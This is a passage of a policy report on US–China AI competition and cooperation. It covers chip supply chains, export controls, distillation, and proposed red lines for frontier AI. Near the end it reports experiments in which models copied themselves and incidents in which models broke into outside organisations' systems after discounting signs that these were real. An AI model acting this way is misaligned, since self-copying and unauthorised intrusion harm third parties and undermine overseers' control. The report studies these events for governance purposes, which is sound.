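Scientists from the two countries have mostly issued joint statements of priorities and have done very little experimental work together on frontier models. In 2024, for example, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua wrote a paper in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and several American academics. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Such statements show that prominent scientists agree about the problem, but don't require anyone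 to share a model or reveal an unpublished result.

Experiments are harder because a serious safety test needs close access to the model. Open weights partly solve this for Chinese models, which American and British government testers have already examined. Chinese researchers can't do the same with closed American models. Joint testing of American models would give them access they don't have now, which makes it more valuable to them and much harder for Washington to approve.

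### Whether scientific ties lead to agreements

The best argument for scientific ties is that they prepare people to carry out an agreement. Researchers who have worked together know each other's terms and methods, and can tell whether a proposed test makes sense. Gallo and colleagues also suggest that countries with growing ties to both sides, such as France, Canada and Japan, could help keep rules compatible.

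US–China joint papers quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, while the two governments became much more hostile to each other. Close ties between scientists therefore don't necessarily make governments more willing to agree. If Ish and colleagues are right that the research communities developed independently of relations between the two governments, joint research can hardly be good evidence about those relations.

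Shared training can even make a rivalry worse. In the 1930s, physicists from Germany, Britain, Denmark and the United States knew each other well and read the same journals. When two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, laboratories abroad confirmed the result within weeks. Physicists who had fled to America then urged the government to act, because they knew how capable their former colleagues in Germany were. AI researchers who know how good the other side's scientists are may likewise find the idea of a race easier to believe.

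Security is also a serious objection. A researcher who moves between labs can take unpublished methods with them, and stealing a few files can save a rival years of work. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets while working with Chinese firms. The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China* describes an older concern, that Chinese partners might use joint work for military purposes. The Stanford Review, a student publication, goes further, arguing that ordinary teaching has strengthened a competitor. It notes that American papers outnumbered Chinese papers five to one at a leading conference in 2021, but that the numbers were almost equal by 2025.

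Broad suspicion also does harm, however. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against the theft of research and technology. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers in those years collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Some of these researchers had alternatives in China that hardly existed ten years earlier.

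Excluding a foreign researcher has backfired on the United States before. In 1950 it withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, because it suspected he was a communist. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. His case shows how much a government can lose by driving out one expert, though it doesn't show that every exclusion backfires.

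A government can largely accept both the objection and the reply, because they are about different things. Strict security around model weights and unpublished training methods protects what is most worth stealing, and it applies to staff of every nationality. Refusing visas to Chinese students in general does much less for security and gives more of them a reason to build their careers in China. American labs would lose the most from such a policy, since more than a third of the leading researchers at US institutions in 2022 came from China.

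Governments could also ease travel rules just for safety researchers. Washington could promise quick visas to a named group of Chinese specialists in testing and alignment, and Beijing could approve their travel in advance. Neither side would have to share a model or slow down a lab. Either government could start without waiting for the other, and a refusal would be a bad sign for any more demanding agreement.

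## Shared chips, models and supply chains

The two AI industries also depend on each other for materials, chips and models. China is strongest in minerals, at the start of the supply chain. The United States and its allies dominate the middle, where companies make chip-making machines, memory and processors. At the end, companies in each country build on the other's models.

| Step | What American companies depend on | What Chinese companies depend on |
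|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | Chinese refineries | Mostly domestic supply |
| Chip-making equipment | Dutch and Japanese machines as well as American ones | The same suppliers, without their best machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC's factories in Taiwan | SMIC at home, and TSMC for imported Nvidia chips |
| Memory | Mainly South Korean suppliers | Stockpiled and smuggled South Korean memory, plus a small domestic supply |
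| Processors | American designs, mainly Nvidia's | Huawei's designs, plus the Nvidia chips both governments allow |
| Data centres | Scarce electricity | Scarce advanced chips |
| Models | Chinese open-weight models for some products | American models to distil |
| Customers | Very little revenue from China | Users abroad for their open models |

### Minerals and machines

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of its gallium. AI labs depend on these materials through their suppliers, which need rare-earth magnets for precision machinery and gallium for power electronics. Beijing began restricting exports of certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Under the October rules, foreign companies would have needed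 Beijing's permission to export goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths.

Beijing suspended the October rules after Trump and Xi agreed their truce in Busan. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the suspension also covers controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Short extensions let Beijing renew the threat several times a year. A cut-off could delay new data centres but would not stop existing ones. The United States is trying to develop its own supply, but new refineries take years to build. In 2025 the Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California.

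China is much weaker in chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print some layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce machines comparable to ASML's until after 2030.

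The United States can't keep this advantage without its allies. Senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If either country sold more freely, China could replace American suppliers much sooner.

### Taiwan

Nvidia designs processors but doesn't make them. As Patel described the process to Huang, TSMC makes them in Taiwan and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and other Taiwanese companies then assemble the servers. TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, but Taiwan still does most of this work. A war or blockade there would cut off most of the advanced chips that American labs use.

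Huawei has relied on Taiwan too. Its leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI. The newer Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC. Huawei cut the area of each die by about 40%, probably because larger dies are more likely to contain defects and SMIC's process is less mature.

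Both countries depend on Taiwanese chips, which gives them a reason to keep the peace around the island. Export controls weaken that reason for China, because it gets fewer AI chips from Taiwan and so would lose fewer if the factories stopped. The controls hardly make an invasion likely, since China still buys huge numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan and a war would do great damage to its economy in other ways. But AI now gives China less reason for caution than it gives the United States.

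### Memory and Huawei's processors

Chinese chipmakers have particular difficulty replacing high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output for 2026 by adding up the memory the company could obtain:

- 750,000 chips with slower memory, which China can make in large amounts;
- 430,000 older chips with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025;
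- 240,000 newer chips with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 newer chips with smuggled HBM.

About a third of the 1.5 million chips would therefore depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch's researchers expect Huawei to use up its stockpile this year.

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia about 23 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's output at roughly 25 times Huawei's. The estimate is uncertain, but even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, Huawei produces only 6% as much as Nvidia.

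Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as its domestic supply, the company would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The comparison leaves out some of Huawei's strengths. Huawei can make up for weak chips by using more of them, since it connects 384 in a single high-speed system, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model generates text, and Huawei's newest chip may offer as much memory speed for the money as Nvidia's. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

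TechNode reported in December 2026, in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, that Huawei's Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. According to Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's newest chips. A cluster of that size could need more of these chips than Epoch expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

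Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models but are only beginning to be used for training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's plausibility as a question to investigate. If the claim is true, China can train a large model without Nvidia, though probably at a higher cost.

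### Horinger and Colossus 2

The difference in chip output shows up in the largest data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the site's cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much electricity its computers could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips.

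Three of the four buildings suited to AI at Horinger seemed to be running, with about 113,000 Ascend chips between them. These chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The researchers' 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, which is between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if their figure for that site is right.

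Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which they expect to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028. This is strong evidence that China can't yet match the largest American training runs at a single site, but weaker evidence about its total computing power, which also includes many smaller sites and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

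### Export controls since 2022

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied with the limits, and the US government later restricted some of those too. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

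But after meeting Xi in late 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. Since January 2026 US officials have reviewed applications individually, and the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

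Beijing then kept most of the chips out. When the first deliveries arrived in August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the stored chips could supply about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

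Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its total revenue, which Xinhua reported as $115.8 billion. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

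The newest American rule took effect on 19 November and deals mainly with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China.
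- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, which is roughly 760 H100s.
- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies there.
- The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The threshold is less than 1% of Horinger's capacity, so the rule could end most large-scale renting if Washington enforces it. Beijing now restricts the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies import, and Washington restricts those they rent. The companies are still finding alternatives. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

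### Whether China has enough computing power

Huang and Patel disagreed about whether China already had plenty of computing power. Several of their claims can now be compared with other evidence.

| Claim | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|
| Huang: China has abundant energy | Well supported |
| Huang: Huawei shipped "millions" of chips in its record year | Too high. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026 |
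| Huang: China has plenty of memory for AI chips | Contradicted. HBM is Huawei's main bottleneck |
| Huang: the United States has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else | Probably too high, and hard to square with his claim that China has plenty |
| Patel: China can produce a tenth as much as the United States | If anything too generous to China, judging by Huawei's output |
| Patel: Huawei's 910C is a half to a third as good as an H200 | Too low for arithmetic. Cottier and Bye put it at about three-quarters of an H100 |

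Huang is right that China's electricity supply is an advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how a vast expansion of generating capacity could help China narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical, but companies still have to make them. To match Nvidia's output this year, Huawei would need to produce nearly 40 million chips, about 26 times as many as Epoch expects.

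Huang also said that China had too much capacity for making chips, which may be true of ordinary chips but not of AI chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei can't make enough AI chips for Chinese customers. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, which buyers would not pay if they had plenty of computing power.

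But Huang was right on a more important point, that China had enough computing power to train a model like Mythos. Within months, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Patel was right that American labs would build such a model first and that China would have fewer chips to run one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had similarly argued that America's lasting advantage was its total computing power, more than the quality of its best model.

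The figures therefore don't support Huang's claim that selling chips to China would make little difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. But Beijing's import policy currently limits H200 use in China more than Washington's export policy does. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now so that its own chip industry can grow.

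### American companies and Chinese open models

American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company whose coding software many programmers use, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These examples don't show how common the practice is.

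The political reaction suggests the dependence is considerable. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. The Center for American Progress reports that American technology companies pushed back strongly and that the administration had not acted by September.

American use of Chinese models gives Beijing much less leverage than its control of minerals does. Beijing can't take back a model that Americans have already downloaded. It could stop its labs from publishing new ones, but American companies could keep using the old models while they switched to American alternatives, which would probably cost more. Chinese labs would also lose users and influence abroad.

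### Distillation of American models

A Chinese lab distils an American model by sending it many questions or tasks and training its own model on the answers, which doesn't require the American model's weights. American labs routinely distil their own models, and the technique is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

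In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

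That defence is only partly convincing. Distillation is standard, but the American complaint is also about fake accounts and breaches of terms of service, which the defence doesn't address.

Officials and insiders disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that, according to one unnamed US official, Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely. Distillation helps explain how Chinese labs stay so close with so few chips, but they have also developed training methods that American labs adopted. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, a small amount of training data for a leading lab.

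As tilmanr and Schaeffer point out, the more Chinese labs depend on American models, the more an American slowdown would slow them too. Even if Chinese labs owe most of their progress to their own research, they would still have far less computing power after drawing level, so overtaking the Americans would probably be harder than catching up has been. American labs might therefore lose less ground by pausing than their lead of three to seven months suggests, but nobody has tested this.

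### Leverage and its limits

Mutual dependence has probably made both governments more cautious. After Washington tightened its chip rules in November, Beijing extended its pause on controls over gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing was waiting to see how Washington enforced the rules while keeping the option to retaliate, and that Xi wanted stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Trump suggested that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

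The Megaspeed delay also shows a drawback of this caution. If Trump is right, an American official feared China's reaction and so put off enforcing a rule that the government considered important to national security. A government that hesitates to enforce its own export rules for this reason might also hesitate to accuse the other side of breaking an agreement on AI.

Each government also has reason to depend less on the other whenever the other exploits that dependence. American chip controls gave Huawei a protected market and Chinese officials a reason to favour it, while China's mineral controls pushed Washington to pay for mines. Epoch projects that Huawei won't catch up with Nvidia before 2030, so the United States will probably keep much of its leverage over chips for several years. But Beijing refused the H200s, which suggests that it wouldn't concede as much for more American chips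 as Washington might hope.

The controls also make talks on AI harder. The Center for American Progress warned that officials could spend all their time on American complaints about distillation and Chinese complaints about chips, leaving none for loss of control. Washington's division of responsibility adds to this risk. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also led the American side in the September AI talks, so Chinese officials are discussing safety with the head of a department that is restricting their access to chips. This makes it difficult to keep the two subjects apart, as Sheehan and others recommend, even if both sides want to.

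## Which red lines both sides could accept

A red line can restrict any of four things:

- A limit on use restricts what people do with AI. Both countries could promise, for example, never to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.
- A limit on capability restricts what a model is able to do, such as copy itself onto other computers without help.
- A limit on conduct restricts what a lab does. A lab might promise not to release a model until it has run a particular test.
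- A limit on pace restricts how fast labs develop stronger models.

Limits on how AI is used are the easiest for both sides to accept, because labs can still build whatever they like. The understandings on nuclear launches and major military actions both limit use.

Limits on the pace of AI development are the hardest for both sides to accept. When Amodei and other American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, reports both reactions. Worrying about AI does not necessarily make Beijing want to slow down. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's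 minister of state security published an essay that same month on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime, even as Beijing rejected the American calls.

Each government seems to suspect that a slowdown would help the other. They can't both be right, but suspicion on either side is enough to prevent a deal. Limits on capability or conduct look more promising, and most detailed proposals are of these two kinds.

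### The scientists' lists

The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track II meetings. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in 2023. They have since met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

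In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on five red lines, which they published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They would rule out any AI system that:

- can copy or improve itself unless people have explicitly approved and helped;
- acts to gain undue power or influence;
- gives anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction;
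- can carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm;
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

Enforcing the other red lines depends on the last one, because test results can't be trusted if a model can fool its testers. The statement also required developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This standard is so high that labs would probably have had to stop releasing frontier models if governments had enforced it strictly.

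Two years later in London, the group took a different approach to hacking. In a statement reprinted in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), it asked governments and developers to set thresholds for hacking ability. A model that reached one would have to be tested, and the lab would have to delay its release. The group wanted these rules set in a legal compact because it did not trust voluntary promises alone.

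The Beijing statement aimed to prevent models from gaining dangerous hacking abilities, while the London statement covers what labs should do once models have them. The change makes sense, because by April 2026 the best models could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The London group expected people with minimal resources to gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. Delaying a model's release would give defenders time to repair their software. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

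It is hard to tell how much these meetings influence governments. In September 2024 Yao, Xue Lan and others called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Three months later TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards, released a draft guide to handling generative AI emergencies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025). The timing suggests a connection, but TC260 may well have started work on the guide before the scientists spoke.

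The same people also tend to appear in several of these efforts. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety research (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists Yao, Xue, Zhang, Russell and Bengio as steering committee members. This overlap makes the number of statements weaker evidence of wide agreement.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has much broader support. It called for governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline they are about to miss. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Zhipu signed as a company, under its international name, Z.ai, but none of the leading American labs did.

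The campaign gives examples of red lines without endorsing any. One would forbid using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The campaign notes that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, already accepted this in a 2021 recommendation. China is a member, yet its authorities still use facial recognition to control people in Xinjiang. A government can easily accept a broad principle that nobody enforces, so acceptance alone is a poor test of a red line.

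### What the companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Zhipu and others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. If it could not reduce them enough, it would not develop or release the model at all. This comes close to a shared red line, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

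*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published policies of this kind, none of them Chinese. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such frameworks cover similar risks but differ in how they divide those risks into levels and manage them. For example, one framework uses scores on public benchmarks as thresholds, while others describe a dangerous ability in words.

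Two American labs, OpenAI and Meta, set their thresholds differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases them on levels of a model's ability. In a passage quoted in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the critical level of hacking ability until it has specified good enough safeguards and security controls. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control, and derives its thresholds from them.

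In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance, signed separate safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix problems promptly. A July 2025 update added a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. The companies did not promise to stop at any particular level of danger. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, but it has not published the results.

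In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the closest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk, according to the laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The two organisations offer the framework as an example for others, so it doesn't bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

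| List | Who supports it | What it limits | What it asks for at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Beijing statement, 2024 | Chinese, American and other scientists | Self-copying and self-improvement, power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks, deception | Developers show beforehand that their systems will not cross a line |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies, including the main American labs and Zhipu | Severe risks, as each company defines them | No development or release if safeguards fall short |
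| Chinese companies' commitments, 2024–25 | Seventeen companies at first, then five more | Security flaws and misuse in high-risk fields | Testing and prompt repairs |
| Shanghai–Concordia framework, 2025 | A nonprofit lab and a social enterprise | Hacking, biological threats, loss of control and other risks | Suspension of development, release or both |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | More than 300 public figures and 90 organisations | No fixed list, but examples of forbidden uses and behaviours | Binding rules from governments |
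| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Levels of dangerous ability, including hacking | A halt to development at the critical level until it has specified safeguards |
| Meta's framework | Meta | Catastrophes in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control | Risk assessment and safeguards based on those outcomes |

### Where the thresholds match

The lists overlap most on biological weapons. The Shanghai framework draws a red line at "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose threshold is a model that lets a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert make a new biological threat. TC260's guidance and California's law on frontier AI also name weapons of mass destruction. The thresholds differ widely. A model that saved a trained biologist a week of reading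 would arguably cross the Shanghai line, but it would not cross the developer's unless someone could use it to make such an agent. Neither government wants terrorists to have these weapons, though, so negotiators would mainly be arguing about where to draw the line.

Definitions of self-replication vary much more. The Beijing statement covers any system able to copy itself without human approval and assistance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* requires a complete working copy on another machine, made without supervision. The developer's threshold is a model that could support itself through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make unlimited copies of itself. A model could easily meet the Beijing definition and still be years away from meeting the developer's. Negotiators who banned "autonomous replication" without choosing a definition would have agreed on very little.

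The two sides could also agree to require a "safety assessment" while disagreeing about what it should test. Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies to register public-facing models and pass an assessment before release. To pass, they must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values" and do not discriminate. A 2025 technical standard covers 31 kinds of risk, mostly related to content, fairness, individual rights and reliability. If an agreement required only a safety assessment before release, Chinese labs and any American lab with its own tests could say they already complied, even if they had never tested whether a model could break out of its operator's network.

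Chinese regulators could probably add such tests without building a new system. CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, assessed fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025 and rated two high risk. Zhang and colleagues report that one of its concerns was how often the models let people without expertise produce complete attack code. American labs have the same concern, so hacking is another good subject for a shared threshold.

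### "Loss of control" in Chinese policy

Chinese writers have no established definition of "loss of control" in AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). They generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what a writer means by control. DigiChina explains that control in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A model could therefore count as out of control if it spreads forbidden political speech, if hackers have taken it over or if it runs only on American chips.

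Xi's usage has moved closer to the one common among safety researchers. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). DigiChina describes this as his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but adds that it isn't clear whether China's leaders worry about alignment. TC260 had already added preventing loss of control to its principles in September 2025.

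An agreement could avoid much of this confusion by describing events instead of using the phrase. It could forbid labs from running a model that copies itself onto a machine its operator does not control, or that keeps working after its operator has ordered it to stop. Plain descriptions can still cause problems, though. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives, as one example, a ban on developing any system that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the rule, read literally, would ban powerful open-weight models. Beijing would almost certainly refuse such a ban.

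### Lines that models have already crossed

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the red line on self-replication. They tested two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, that were far weaker than today's. They gave each model tools for running commands on a computer and told it to copy itself. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's did in nine.

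The experiment showed that the models could do the technical work of copying themselves, but not that they would try to escape, since the researchers had told them to make the copies. The models also had access to their own files, so they didn't have to break into a secure server or pay for a new one. Whether they crossed the Beijing line depends on how one reads it, because they copied themselves without human assistance but arguably with human approval.

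Seven months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models against its own framework and found that none had crossed a red line. On self-replication, most were in the green zone and a few reasoning models were in the yellow zone. The two groups reached different conclusions partly because they defined the line differently. A government that wanted to keep a model on the market could cite the more lenient definition.

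The laboratory's hacking results show how quickly a line can become outdated. In July 2025 none of the 18 models had crossed even the yellow line, and the best solved a quarter of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. A February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, which solved simple and moderately difficult exercises quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning. Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The update had tested one of Anthropic's mid-range models, so it probably understated what the best models could do. Even so, negotiators who relied on it would have thought they had more time than they did.

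The most serious evidence comes from the incidents of July 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's incidents happened during security tests, according to an assessment it published in September. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and continued. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

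Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks the attack on Hugging Face gives the "most visceral evidence" yet of how a loss of control might unfold. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying that the United States could influence China greatly by being honest about what it has observed and how it is responding. The incidents could also help in negotiations because American officials can't easily present a rule against such intrusions as a restraint on Chinese labs alone.

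It is less clear that the incidents crossed the Beijing statement's line on cyberattacks, which covers only attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This wording is weak because nobody can say that a model has crossed the line until the damage is done, and a lab whose model broke into a hospital's computer systems without damaging anything could say it had complied.

No government or lab had promised to keep the Beijing line, so the Fudan result and the July incidents are weak evidence of whether a binding red line would hold. The evidence against voluntary promises seems stronger, because the Seoul signatories had promised to manage severe risks and several of them still lost track of what their models were doing.

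Countries have previously agreed on limits after a disaster. Armies used poison gas throughout the First World War, and in 1925 governments signed a protocol against using it in war. The protocol did not forbid countries to own chemical weapons, and a treaty that did took effect only in 1997. Inspectors have since overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

AI is likely to be similar in that governments will find it easier to restrict what labs do with a dangerous ability than to remove the ability. The two models in the Fudan study are on computers all over the world, so a ban on models that can copy themselves came too late for them. The pauses that followed the July incidents suggest that a rule about how labs test and contain their models can still work after an accident.

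### A draft rule on cyberattacks

Suppose the two governments wanted to turn "no AI-directed cyberattacks on outside systems" into a rule that a lab could follow. They would first have to decide whether it covered what a model can do or what it does. A ban on the ability would catch the best models in both countries, including Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would also take away a tool that defenders use to find flaws. A rule about unauthorised intrusions is more realistic. It might look like this:

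| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
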